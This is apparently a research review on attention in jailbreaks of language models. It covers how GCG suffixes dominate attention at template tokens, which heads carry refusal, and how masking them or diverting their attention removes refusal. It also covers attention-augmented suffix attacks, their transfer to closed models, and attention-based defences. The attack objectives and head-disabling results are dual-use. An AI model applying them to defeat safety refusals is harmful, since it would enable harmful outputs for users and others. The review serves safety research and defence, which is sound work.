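Let y_j be the contribution of token j in one layer. Each head multiplies its attention weight on j by j's value vector and converts the result to the format of the residual stream, and y_j is the sum over all heads. The layer's whole attention output, y, is the sum of y_j over all tokens. The dominance score of a span T, such as the suffix, is then:

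dominance of T = (Σ_{j in T} y_j) · y / (y · y)

The dot product counts only the part of the span's contribution that points in the same direction as the total. Suppose the total is (4, 0), of which the suffix contributes (3, 2) and the other tokens (1, −2). The suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75, and the other tokens have the remaining 0.25. The scores of all tokens add up to 1, but a single span can score above 1 or below 0 if the contributions partly cancel.

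The researchers compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text on 30 harmful requests: random characters or words, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, insistent demands for a harmless opening, and handwritten jailbreaks that demand compliance. The GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as the other kinds, averaged over the upper half of the layers. In successful attacks, the request's dominance was very low. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15.

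All the added texts were about 20 tokens long, so length can't explain the difference. The comparison texts are a better control than a row of x's in place of the jailbreak text, because most were meaningful and some were forceful instructions. But the handwritten jailbreaks had much lower dominance than the GCG suffixes, so extreme dominance may be specific to optimised suffixes. Dominance also varied widely among GCG attacks that failed, which suggests a high score doesn't guarantee success.

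### Dominance and universality

For each of 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged the dominance score over several harmful requests and measured its Spearman correlation with universality. This correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. It was highest in layers 18 to 21, reaching 0.55 in layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), and was absent in the first and last layers. The researchers selected the layer using 10 requests and found similar values on 20 others, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best layer for one set of requests. In Qwen2.5, with 100 suffixes, the correlation reached 0.62 in layer 21.

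To check whether dominance simply reflects an attack's success, the researchers repeated the comparison using only prompts that the model refused. Suffixes with higher universality still tended to have higher dominance. The length of the answer can't affect the dominance score either, because the score comes from a single pass over the prompt before the model writes anything.

Even so, a correlation of 0.55 is moderate. Its square is about 0.3, so dominance accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in the universality ranking. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, since many of the suffixes came from different steps of the same search and so are not independent. The most universal suffixes consistently had very high dominance, so high dominance seems necessary for high universality but not sufficient. The link is probably causal, because rewarding attention to the suffix during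 the search made suffixes more universal, and weakening the strongest attention links to the template tokens made attacks fail more often.

### What dominance leaves unexplained

The dominance score measures how much of the attention output at the template tokens comes from the suffix, but not whether that output pushes the model towards refusal or away from it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had already connected attention with refusal, though only for one suffix on Qwen 1.8B. Across 128 harmful requests, the suffix strongly suppressed activation along the residual stream direction associated with refusal, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight heads that normally contribute most to this direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

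Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined direction on a much larger scale, with 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models. They measured how far each suffix pushed the model's internal state away from the refusal direction, and whether it worked on requests it had not been optimised for. This push was the strongest predictor of success in three of the models, but in Vicuna the request's own position along the refusal direction mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen2.5 3B, but by only about 3 in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers didn't measure attention, so it is unclear how much of the push comes from the suffix's dominance at the template tokens.

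The feed-forward layers may also contribute to the suffix's effect. Patching the attention outputs can't isolate what these layers contribute, because once the attention outputs match those of the successful run, the feed-forward outputs do too.

It is also unclear whether this account extends to other arrangements of the prompt. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found in *Beyond Suffixes* that when the optimised text came before the request, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request, even though the attacks succeeded. The request's tokens can attend to text before them, so they may pass on its influence indirectly. They cannot do this for a suffix, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to later tokens.

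The causal evidence is also narrow, because the knockout and patching experiments covered only GCG suffixes on a model with about 2 billion parameters. The largest model in any part of the study had 8 billion. The dominance score adds up all the heads in a layer, so it can't show whether the suffix displaces the request in all of them or mainly in a few that matter for refusal.

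## Which attention heads carry refusal

Researchers look for the heads that matter for refusal by disabling some of them and checking whether the model still refuses. Their results appear to conflict. One team made Llama 2 answer most harmful requests by disturbing a single head. Another removed 20 heads with almost no effect, even though diverting attention in the same layers often produced a jailbreak.

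### Flattening a head's attention or shrinking its output

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) score a head by disabling it and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful request change, using KL divergence. They reason that refusals all start in much the same way, so a large change probably means a shift towards compliance. A head would also score highly if disabling it just confused the model, so they then check the model's answers.

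They disabled heads in two ways. Flattening multiplies the query or key matrix by a number close to zero. This makes all the attention logits nearly equal, so a token at position i gives each of the i tokens it can attend to a weight of about 1/i. The head still writes to the residual stream, but its output is roughly a plain average of the value vectors. Shrinking multiplies the value matrix by the small number instead, which leaves the attention weights unchanged and makes the head's output almost zero.

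Flattening the highest-scoring head for each request increased the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B Chat answered, from 4% to 64% averaged over three datasets. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on the same base model, the share rose from 27% to 55%.

The team also looked for heads that matter across many requests. They recorded the final layer's activations for a dataset of harmful requests and measured how far disabling a head rotated the main directions in those activations. Their search method, Sahara, selects the head with the largest effect, keeps it disabled and repeats the search. Disabling three heads chosen this way in Llama 2 raised the success rate to 72%. Flattening each of the model's 1,024 heads separately made hardly any difference in most cases.

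The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points, when they disabled between one and five heads.

| Model and choice of heads | Flattening, Malicious Instruct | Flattening, JailbreakBench | Shrinking, Malicious Instruct | Shrinking, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, same heads for the whole dataset | +68 | +63 | +2 | 0 |
| Llama 2, heads chosen for each request | +46 | +50 | +22 | +30 |
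| Vicuna, same heads for the whole dataset | +11 | +33 | +13 | +8 |
| Vicuna, heads chosen for each request | +20 | +33 | +15 | +10 |

The top row resolves much of the apparent conflict. Shrinking a head is close to what most researchers mean by removing it, and shrinking the same heads for every request had almost no effect on Llama 2. The large effect came from keeping heads active but giving them the wrong attention weights. This pattern is weaker in the other rows, and for Vicuna it disappears on one dataset. The two methods' top ten heads also overlap little, so the columns may compare different heads.

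### Masking the heads that write along the refusal direction

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that removal can work if it covers enough of the right heads. They start from the refusal direction r in the residual stream. If O_h is what head h adds to the residual stream at the last input token, its score is:

score of h = |O_h · r| / ‖r‖

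For each of 50 AdvBench requests, they ranked the heads by this score and masked the top ones by setting their outputs to zero. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge whether the answers were harmful. Masking a few dozen heads made all four tested models much more likely to give harmful answers. In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote detailed harmful instructions with 50 of its heads masked, about 5% of the total.

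Masking more heads eventually damaged the models' language. With 200 heads masked, Qwen 7B began 46% of its answers by saying it wasn't sure what the user meant, and the other models' answers also became short or incoherent at around 200 heads. The curves cover only the top-ranked heads, so they don't show how much harm masking 50 random heads would do.

The score also uses an absolute value, so a head that pushes against refusal ranks as highly as one that pushes just as strongly towards it. Masking the top 50 may therefore remove some heads of each kind, in which case the measured effect is the net effect of removing both.

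Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduce the combined score of the eight top-ranked heads. Different attacks weakened different heads. One almost silenced a head in layer 12 of Llama 2 while raising the score of another in layer 16.

### Removing heads or diverting their attention

Srivastava and Panda measured each head's attention mass on the system prompt while the model wrote its answer. They averaged this over 200 HarmBench requests and called the highest-scoring heads safety-critical. They then zeroed the outputs of the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 heads and sent each model 50 harmful requests. At most one refusal per model turned into compliance, and zeroing 20 heads had no more effect than zeroing 5.

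The Attention Redistribution Attack inserts five tokens between the system prompt and the request. Its objective rewards low attention to the system prompt in the three layers where safety-critical heads are most concentrated, but doesn't directly reward a harmful answer.

| Model | Refusals lost after zeroing 20 heads | Attack success | Average fall in attention to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
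| Mistral-7B | 1 of 39 | 36% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 of 49 | 30% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 of 50 | 1% | 46% |

In one Mistral example, a head's attention to the system prompt fell from about three-quarters to a tenth, and the inserted tokens received 74%. In Llama 3, all 60 successful attacks cut attention to the system prompt by more than 55%.

Srivastava and Panda attribute the contrast between zeroing a head and diverting its attention to what later layers receive. Zeroing a head removes one term from the residual stream, but other heads and feed-forward layers supply enough of the same information for the model to refuse. A diverted head still adds a vector, but computes it from the wrong tokens. Later layers don't receive the head's attention pattern, so they process this vector as if it came from the safety instructions.

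Diverting the attention of a few heads could stop a model from refusing even if removing those heads would not. Suppose, as a toy example, that ten heads each add 1 to a refusal score, and the model refuses if the total is above 5. Removing two heads leaves 8, so the model still refuses. If diverted attention makes those two heads add −2 each, the total falls to 4 and the model complies. This only works if the diverted heads lower the score, because a diverted head that added nothing would have the same effect as a removed one.

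The experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism, because the inserted tokens change the input to every head, while zeroing changes only the chosen heads. A closer comparison would keep the prompt unchanged and overwrite the attention weights of the same 20 heads. Zhou and colleagues' flattening experiment is closer to this because it alters only a few heads, and it is better evidence that wrong attention can do more damage than a missing head.

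A preliminary test on ten requests compared different objectives. In Llama 3, rewarding low attention in the chosen heads succeeded on three requests, while rewarding a compliant answer directly succeeded on none. In Mistral, these objectives succeeded on five and four requests respectively, so targeting attention made little difference.

Srivastava and Panda suggest that Gemma resists the attack because its top 20 heads are spread across 14 layers, and no layer holds a large share. Llama 3 has nine of its top 20 in the first layer. But Mistral's top 20 are spread across 12 layers, nearly as many as Gemma's, and the attack succeeded most often on that model. As the researchers acknowledge, the three models also differ in their training data, tokenizers and safety training.

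### Different rankings, different heads

The three teams probably studied largely different heads. Sahara mostly finds heads in early layers, whereas Huang and colleagues' top heads are in the middle and later layers. Their score counts only what a head writes directly along the refusal direction, so an early head can score low and still matter if later layers depend on the information it gathers to produce a refusal.

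A head can attend to the system prompt without being important in either sense. Zhou and colleagues left out system prompts when ranking heads, because a prompt can make even a model with no safety training refuse. When they gave two base Llama models written safety instructions and a few sample answers, the models complied with almost no harmful requests. A chat model that has learned to refuse without a system prompt may not need the heads that attend to it, which would explain why zeroing them did so little.

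The number of heads may matter too. *First Token Matters* (2026) selects 200 heads in Llama 3.1 8B by tracing how strongly the connections between heads affect refusal. If refusal involves close to that many, removing 20 would leave most of them in place. But the researchers chose the cutoff of 200, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that most heads contribute very little to the refusal signal. Both results could be true if a few heads contribute strongly and many others a little.

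### Could attention sinks explain the scores?

Srivastava and Panda's system prompt score seems to exclude the start marker. Many heads in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B give the first token at least 80% of their attention, but the highest system prompt score in Llama 3 8B was 59%. This matters because the system prompt comes at the start of the input, where the attention sink usually is. If the score included the start marker, many of the heads they identified as safety-critical could simply be heads with strong sinks.

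Sinks could still distort the ranking. A head with a strong sink has little attention left for the system prompt, so heads without one tend to rank higher. Sinks are usually weak in the lowest layers, and nine of Llama 3's top 20 heads are in the first layer. A head there that spread its attention evenly would score highly just because the system prompt was long. Repeating the ranking with an unrelated system prompt of the same length would show whether the heads respond specifically to safety instructions.

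An attention sink might also explain why diverting a head has a larger effect than removing it, even if the head has no role in refusal. Removing a head that attends mainly to the sink changes little, but forcing it to attend elsewhere makes it add a vector that later layers wouldn't normally receive. This can't be the whole explanation, because many heads in Llama 2 have strong sinks, yet flattening most of its heads one at a time did no harm.

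### Could keyword scoring inflate the success rate?

Keyword scorers can inflate the attack success rate (ASR) by counting evasive answers and nonsense as compliance. Srivastava and Panda write that their keyword scorer may count too many refusals, but they wrongly claim that it "cannot inflate ASR".

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that zeroing any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left refusal unchanged. A check of the logits confirmed that the edits were taking effect. Zeroing all the attention in the first layer seemed to eliminate refusal completely because the keyword scorer found no refusal phrases, but the answers were gibberish.

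This kind of error could make Srivastava and Panda's attack look more successful than it was. Their finding that zeroing did little is fairly secure, because the error could only have inflated the number of refusals lost after zeroing, and that number was at most one. Their published sample answers include real compliance, such as a phishing email, so the attack does sometimes work. Judging all 132 reported successes on Mistral and Llama 3 with a trained classifier would show how often.

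The other two studies are less prone to this error. Huang and colleagues used a trained classifier. Zhou and colleagues used keywords, but their long list included "However" and "harmful", and they counted very short or repetitive answers as failures. Their success rate fell when they disabled more than about three heads, partly because the model started producing nonsense.

### From attention to the feed-forward layers

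If a diverted head misleads later layers, its effect should pass through them. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tested this in 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. (MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is another name for the feed-forward layer.) They measured how far the residual stream favours refusal at any point by converting it into logits z for the next token:

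refusal evidence = log Σ_r exp(z_r) − log Σ_c exp(z_c)

Here r runs over words typical of refusals and c over words typical of compliance. The change in this quantity when a layer adds its output shows how much that output favours refusal. Weng and colleagues compared this change between harmful and harmless prompts, since an output that favoured refusal equally for both wouldn't be responding to harm. They also trained simple classifiers to detect harmful prompts from each layer's outputs.

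Harmful prompts were easier to detect from the attention outputs than from the feed-forward outputs, especially in early layers. In all 18 chat models, the feed-forward layers did more than attention to turn this signal into refusal, mostly near the end of the network. Training the base models into chat models strengthened this feed-forward contribution in every base-chat pair, but didn't consistently make harm easier to detect.

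An earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this division of labour. They replaced the attention parameters of a chat model with those of its base model and left everything else unchanged. The combined model was almost as safe as the chat model, so the attention patterns needed for refusal seem to come largely from pretraining.

Weng and colleagues then altered attention in earlier layers, which shifted the refusal evidence at the end. Resetting the later feed-forward outputs to their original values cancelled much more of this shift than resetting the later attention outputs. This supports the claim that a wrong attention output causes damage through later layers. But the experiment measured the balance between refusal and compliance words rather than complete answers, and it didn't compare diverted heads with missing ones.

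Removing components leads to the same conclusion. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives every attention head and every neuron (a single unit within a layer) a switch that keeps or removes it. It trains the switches on 100 examples to find a small set of components, called a circuit, whose removal stops the model refusing while preserving its other abilities. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers, as judged by Llama Guard 3. AgentHarm is a separate set of harmful tasks for AI agents.

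| Components removed | Requests similar to the training set | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% |

Reaching a 60% success rate by removing only heads required removing about 91 of them, even though the method searches for the most effective set. This also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 10.4 points, compared with 5.5 points when only neurons were removed. Refusal in this model evidently depends on some heads, but it is much easier to disable by removing a small fraction of the neurons.

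The switches are trained to produce compliance, so training may find an efficient way to break refusal rather than the components that normally produce it. The reverse test is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues kept only 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, and the remaining model gave no harmful answers to similar requests. They take this as proof that the circuit is sufficient for refusal, but a model that could no longer write sensible text would get the same score. They report this problem in another experiment, where badly trained switches eliminated harmful behaviour by ruining the model.

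They also use the circuit to guide fine-tuning. After training for helpfulness, a model fine-tuned this way gave harmless answers to about 94% of AdvBench requests, down from 95%. With a standard fine-tuning method, the figure fell to 89.3%.

### Heads that suppress refusal

Removing heads can also make a model refuse more. Yin and colleagues, who discovered the refusal cliff in reasoning models, traced this sudden drop in refusal to a small number of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers. They took each head's output at the end of the reasoning, set the other heads in the layer to zero and gave the result to their refusal classifier. Most heads had little influence, but a few, which they call refusal suppression heads, pushed strongly against refusal.

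Zeroing about 3% of heads, chosen by this score, cut the attack success rate to below 10%. Two of the models started at about 32% on JailbreakBench requests. Removing these heads helped because they were adding something harmful. In the toy example, deleting a head that adds −2 raises the total by 2, whereas deleting one of many heads that add 1 barely changes it.

The classifier may detect harmful topics as well as refusal, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance came from ordinary conversations. Scoring heads in isolation also misses any effect they have through later layers. The drop in harmful answers is stronger evidence than the scores that these heads matter.

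Yin and colleagues don't recommend removing heads as a practical defence. A head can serve several purposes, other components can compensate for its loss, and removing too many makes the output collapse. They instead used the refusal cliff to choose training data, picking the 700 of about 40,000 examples in which predicted refusal dropped most. Training on these cut the attack success rate on JailbreakBench to 5% in one model and 3% in another, compared with 2.5% and 1% after training on the full set.

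### Training refusal into more heads

Huang and colleagues took their results to mean that safety training relies on too few heads. Their remedy, attention head dropout, switches off a random half of the heads at each step of safety training and scales up the outputs of the rest to compensate. The model can't rely on any particular head, so it has to learn to refuse in several ways at once. They trained on the models' own responses to 256 harmful instructions and added ordinary instructions without dropout to preserve general abilities.

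After this training, harmful answers increased much more gradually as the researchers masked the top-ranked heads. The models also resisted four jailbreak attacks: two versions of AutoDAN, an improved version of GCG called SI-GCG, and an adaptive attack guided by the model's output probabilities. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after training.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive attack |
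|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

On harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, Llama 2 refused 2 points more often than before and the other three models refused slightly less often, so refusing everything doesn't explain this result. Scores on general benchmarks fell by at most about 2.5 points.

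These are large improvements, but some of the gain could come from the extra refusal training, because the comparison is with the original models and not with models fine-tuned on the same data without dropout. Dropout also prepares a model for missing heads, whereas the Attention Redistribution Attack leaves every head active and changes what the heads attend to. A model that tolerates losing half its heads might still be vulnerable if a few of them pass on the wrong information.

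## Gradient-based attacks that include attention in their objective

GCG requires white-box access, meaning the attacker can see a model's weights and internal computations. These include the model's attention weights, so the search for a suffix can reward attention to particular tokens as well as a particular output. If shifting attention helps cause jailbreaks, this search should find better suffixes than GCG alone. Reported gains vary widely, and some of the largest come from a study that also changed the search's starting point and the number of added tokens.

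### What GCG rewards

GCG gives each candidate suffix a loss, which is a score that the search tries to lower. The loss is the negative log probability that the model starts its answer with a short affirmative opening chosen by the attacker:

GCG loss = −log p(opening | system prompt, request, suffix)

The loss is 4.6 when the opening has a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50% and zero at 100%. Gradients estimate how small changes to the input would affect the loss, and the search uses them to choose which replacement tokens to try.

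The GCG loss depends only on how likely the model is to produce the target opening, so a suffix that makes this opening 99% likely gets a nearly perfect score even if the model then refuses. A model that begins by agreeing often goes on to comply, but not always. The knockout experiments showed that a successful suffix usually has to influence more than the opening, and the loss rewards this only indirectly.

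The loss may also be a poor guide for the search. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) compared GCG with a version that tries random replacement tokens, using 50 examples of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads. Averaged over several runs, the gradients gave no clear advantage. However, they did seem to help in *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which compared 14 search methods. One gradient-based method ranked about third on average, while a similar version without gradients ranked about fifth.

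### What an attention term adds

An attention term lowers the loss of suffixes that attract more attention:

combined loss = GCG loss − λ × attention on the suffix

The constant λ sets how much the attention term contributes to the objective. For this term, Wang and colleagues' AttnGCG uses the average last-layer attention weight from the tokens of the affirmative opening to the suffix.

Increasing attention on the suffix might help the attack because it leaves less for the system prompt and the request, which could weaken refusal. It may also provide a measure of the search's progress before the target opening becomes much more likely. A suffix that attracts attention regardless of the request's topic should also work on more requests.

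But a suffix can attract a lot of attention without making the model more likely to comply, and a model that pays too little attention to the request may write something irrelevant. Wang and colleagues keep the GCG loss partly to prevent this. They note that AutoDAN left less attention on each token of the request than AttnGCG did (0.012 versus 0.042), yet succeeded less often on Llama 2 7B (35% versus 58%). Differences in prompt length may explain some of the attention gap. The Attention Redistribution Attack lacks this safeguard because it rewards only low attention to the system prompt.

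### AttnGCG's gains and sampling error

Wang and colleagues compared GCG and AttnGCG on 100 AdvBench requests, with the same number of search steps and GPT-4 as the judge. They first optimised a separate suffix for each request. In a second experiment, they optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others.

| Model | Separate suffixes, GCG | Separate suffixes, AttnGCG | Shared suffix, GCG | Shared suffix, AttnGCG |
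|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 48% | 58% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 47% | 51% | 81% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 42% | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 73% | 81% | 73% | 84% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 63% | 75% | 85% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94% | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 83% | 89% | 85% | 98% |
| Average | 64.3% | 70.6% | 80.3% | 91.7% |

With separate suffixes, the gains range from 1 to 12 points. If two methods each succeed about 65% of the time on independent samples of 100 requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so none of the seven gains would be convincing on its own. But both methods were tried on the same requests, so a better test would compare the number of requests on which only GCG succeeded with the number on which only AttnGCG did. Those numbers can't be calculated from the success rates.

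The average gain of 6.3 points is more convincing. Its margin of error is about 4.5 points if all the results are treated as independent. AttnGCG also did better on all seven models, which would happen once in 128 times if each method were equally likely to come out ahead. The true margin of error is probably wider, because the models faced the same requests and several belong to the same family.

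The gains from a shared suffix are larger, at 24 points for Llama 3. But each figure comes from a single suffix, and GCG suffixes made the same way can differ greatly in how many requests they work on. One lucky search could produce a gap of this size, although luck is less likely to explain gains on all seven models.

AttnGCG also seems to reduce late refusals. The average gap between the keyword score and the GPT-4 score fell from 9.8 points with GCG to 7.4 with AttnGCG. For the two Gemma models, it fell from 23.5 to 15.5.

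Ordinary GCG already shifts attention away from the request, which may partly explain the modest gains. The average attention on each token of the request fell from 0.058 at the start of the search to 0.046 with GCG and 0.042 with AttnGCG. The drop with GCG was therefore about three-quarters as large as the drop with AttnGCG.

The gains are also small compared with the differences between published results for GCG itself. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published GCG success rates on Llama 2 7B from 23.7% to 88%, all for AdvBench requests. An improvement of a few points could easily depend on how carefully a team ran GCG.

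### Attention Eclipse and its extra tokens

*Attention Eclipse* (Zaree, Mamun and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains. The attack strengthens existing jailbreaks by rewording part of the request and adding tokens optimised to shift the model's attention. The objective rewards more attention from the reworded text to the original harmful text, which helps the model recover the meaning. It also rewards less attention from the adversarial suffix to the harmful text, which is meant to avoid a refusal.

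On Llama 2 7B, this raised GCG's success rate from 67.9% to 91.2% and cut the average time per prompt from 665 seconds to 189. A gain of 23 points would be well outside sampling error even with only 100 requests. The same additions raised the success rate of AutoDAN from 30.4% to 58.5%, and that of ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and nests them in other tasks, from 51.2% to 76.9%.

But much of the gain for GCG came from the starting point of the search. The 91.2% result used starting tokens already optimised on simpler prompts. With a random start, the attack succeeded 71.2% of the time and took 673 seconds, so it was only 3 percentage points better than GCG and no faster.

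The strengthened attack also used more tokens than GCG, adding 15 to GCG's 20. When Pandya and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist prompt injection, increasing GCG's budget from 20 tokens to 35 raised its success rate from 12.5% to 45%. That test had only 40 examples, and the extra tokens also went in a different place, but the change is too large to ignore. Zaree and colleagues would need to compare their attack with GCG using 35 tokens and an equally good starting point to isolate the effect of attention.

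*Mask-GCG* (2025) removes suffix tokens that contribute little while keeping the attack effective, so more tokens don't always make a suffix stronger. A longer suffix may help mainly by giving the search more options.

Pandya and colleagues compared attacks with equal token budgets. Their method, ASTRA, first searches for tokens that increase attention to the injected instruction, then starts GCG from those tokens. ASTRA gives more weight to attention heads whose attention has a larger effect on the probability of the desired output.

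| Tokens | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, ASTRA | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

ASTRA did better with every budget, so the attention objective seems to help beyond the effect of extra tokens. This benefit may not carry over fully to jailbreaks. In prompt injection, the attacker wants the model to follow one harmless-looking instruction and ignore the rest, so increasing attention to that instruction directly helps. A jailbreak has no such simple target, because the model must still attend to the harmful request to answer it.

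In one jailbreak experiment, Zaree and colleagues separated the effect of attention from that of token count. They optimised the same added tokens either to lower or to raise attention from the suffix to the harmful text. When the tokens lowered attention, the jailbreak succeeded within two steps. When they raised it, the GCG loss stopped falling and the attack failed. This is better evidence that the direction of the shift matters, but it comes from only one prompt.

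### Rewarding attention from the template tokens

The knockout experiments suggest a more precise target, the attention that the template tokens just before the answer give to the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a reward for this attention across almost all layers. They used attention weights as a simple substitute for the dominance score, because a token's contribution grows in proportion to its weight. They found that targeting this attention was more effective for universality than targeting the answer's attention to the suffix, as AttnGCG does.

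They optimised each suffix on one of ten requests and repeated the experiment three times. The table shows average universality, the share of other harmful requests on which a suffix works.

| Model | GCG | GCG with attention term |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% ± 2.1 | 20.9% ± 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% ± 0.5 | 9.5% ± 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% ± 3.1 | 38.6% ± 2.8 |

If the margins are standard errors, the gains for Gemma2 and Llama 3.1 are nearly three times the error on the difference, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The gain for Qwen2.5 is smaller than the error. The attention term did not require extra computation or a longer suffix, so this comparison is cleaner than the one in Attention Eclipse.

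The usual way to make a suffix universal is to optimise it on many requests at once, which takes as much computation as a separate search for each. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared one suffix optimised on ten requests with ten suffixes optimised separately. With the attention term, at least one of the ten beat the shared suffix in two of three trials on Gemma2 and in all three on the other models. An attacker would still have to test all ten to find the best, and on Gemma2 only 6% of the separately optimised suffixes beat the shared one.

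Starting the search from a handwritten jailbreak, with no attention term, improved universality by a similar amount in most cases. It also gave the suffix high dominance from the beginning, so both changes may work partly through attention.

Ben-Tov and Sharif, two members of the same team, later repeated the test on a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, with less success. They ran 45 searches with the attention term, each on one request, and the median universality was slightly below that of the standard objective. When they optimised each suffix on ten requests at once, the term raised the median to about 1.5 times the standard result, but they ran only seven such searches. When they added the term to two stronger attacks, it instead improved results for single requests and worsened them for groups of ten.

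This doesn't rule out an effect on Gemma 3, because Ben-Tov and Sharif used a different search method and took the weight of the attention term from earlier work. The original experiments tuned that weight for each model. But an attacker can't rely on the attention term to help with a new model. In the same tests, a handwritten jailbreak template filled with meaningless characters reached 72% universality, and adding an optimised suffix raised the average by at most about 6 points when the search used single requests.

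### Attacks through images

*Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) extended the idea to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Its attack alters an image to draw attention away from the system prompt and role markers and towards the image. On Qwen-VL, this succeeded on 94.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 68.8% for an attack that optimised only the output. In a separate test, restoring attention to the system prompt without changing the image cut the success rate from 88% to 26%. This is direct evidence that changing attention can undo the attack, although strengthening the system prompt might also stop attacks that work in some other way.

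### Why the attacks transfer

An attacker can't run a gradient search on a closed model, so these attacks have to transfer from an open one. Wang and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama 2 7B and Mixtral and tried them on six closed models. AttnGCG raised the average success rate from GCG's 42.7% to 45.5%, but four of the six models were versions of GPT-3.5. On the other two, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, the average rose only from 6% to 7%. On the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash, GCG succeeded 0.5% of the time and AttnGCG 1%.

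Zaree and colleagues take their transfer results as a sign that changes in attention carry over between architectures. Prompts made on Llama 2 7B with the strengthened GCG attack succeeded 16.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 15.2% on DeepSeek-Chat, compared with 13.5% and 10.0% for ordinary GCG. But nobody measured attention in these closed or separately hosted models, so the prompts may have worked for other reasons, such as the rewording of the request, which could help on any model.

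Much of the success also depends on the original attack and the target model. ReNeLLM reached 67.3% on GPT-4o-mini without any attention objective, far more than GCG did with one. AutoDAN succeeded 92.3% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 30.4% on Llama 2 7B, the model its prompts were made on, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was easier to break. Models may also share weaknesses because they learn from similar text and receive similar safety training. Researchers could test the attention explanation by transferring suffixes from one open model to another and measuring whether they also dominate the template tokens in the second.

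### Newer models

None of these studies tested an attention objective on a model released in 2026. The newest model in the jailbreak experiments that used an attention term was Gemma 3, from 2025. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked Gemma 4, released in 2026, but only to compare search methods under the standard GCG loss. Li and colleagues published their image attack in 2026, but tested it on older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5.

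## Defences that act on attention

An attacker can usually change only the text a model reads, but whoever runs the model can also change its attention weights directly or monitor them for signs of an attack. Several defences of this kind work well against attacks that researchers prepared in advance. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it, are a harder test.

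### Sharpening attention over the prompt

Hu and colleagues designed Attention Sharpening to counter attention slipping, the drop in attention to a harmful request during a jailbreak. The method divides the attention logits of the prompt's tokens by a temperature T below 1, which widens the gaps between them. When the model generates the next piece of its answer from token k, the new attention weight on prompt token j is:

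new a_kj = M_k × exp(z_kj / T) / Σ_t exp(z_kt / T)

The sum covers only the prompt's tokens, and M_k is token k's original attention mass on the whole prompt. Multiplying by M_k preserves this mass, so sharpening only redistributes attention within the prompt. For example, if a prompt has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, they split its attention about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and about 92%, 7.5% and 0.6% at a temperature of 0.4.

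Hu and colleagues tested the method on prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR that had already jailbroken four open models. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a prompt until it works. To check for side effects, they used AlpacaEval, in which the tested model and an older OpenAI model both answer 805 ordinary instructions and GPT-4 picks the better answer to each. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

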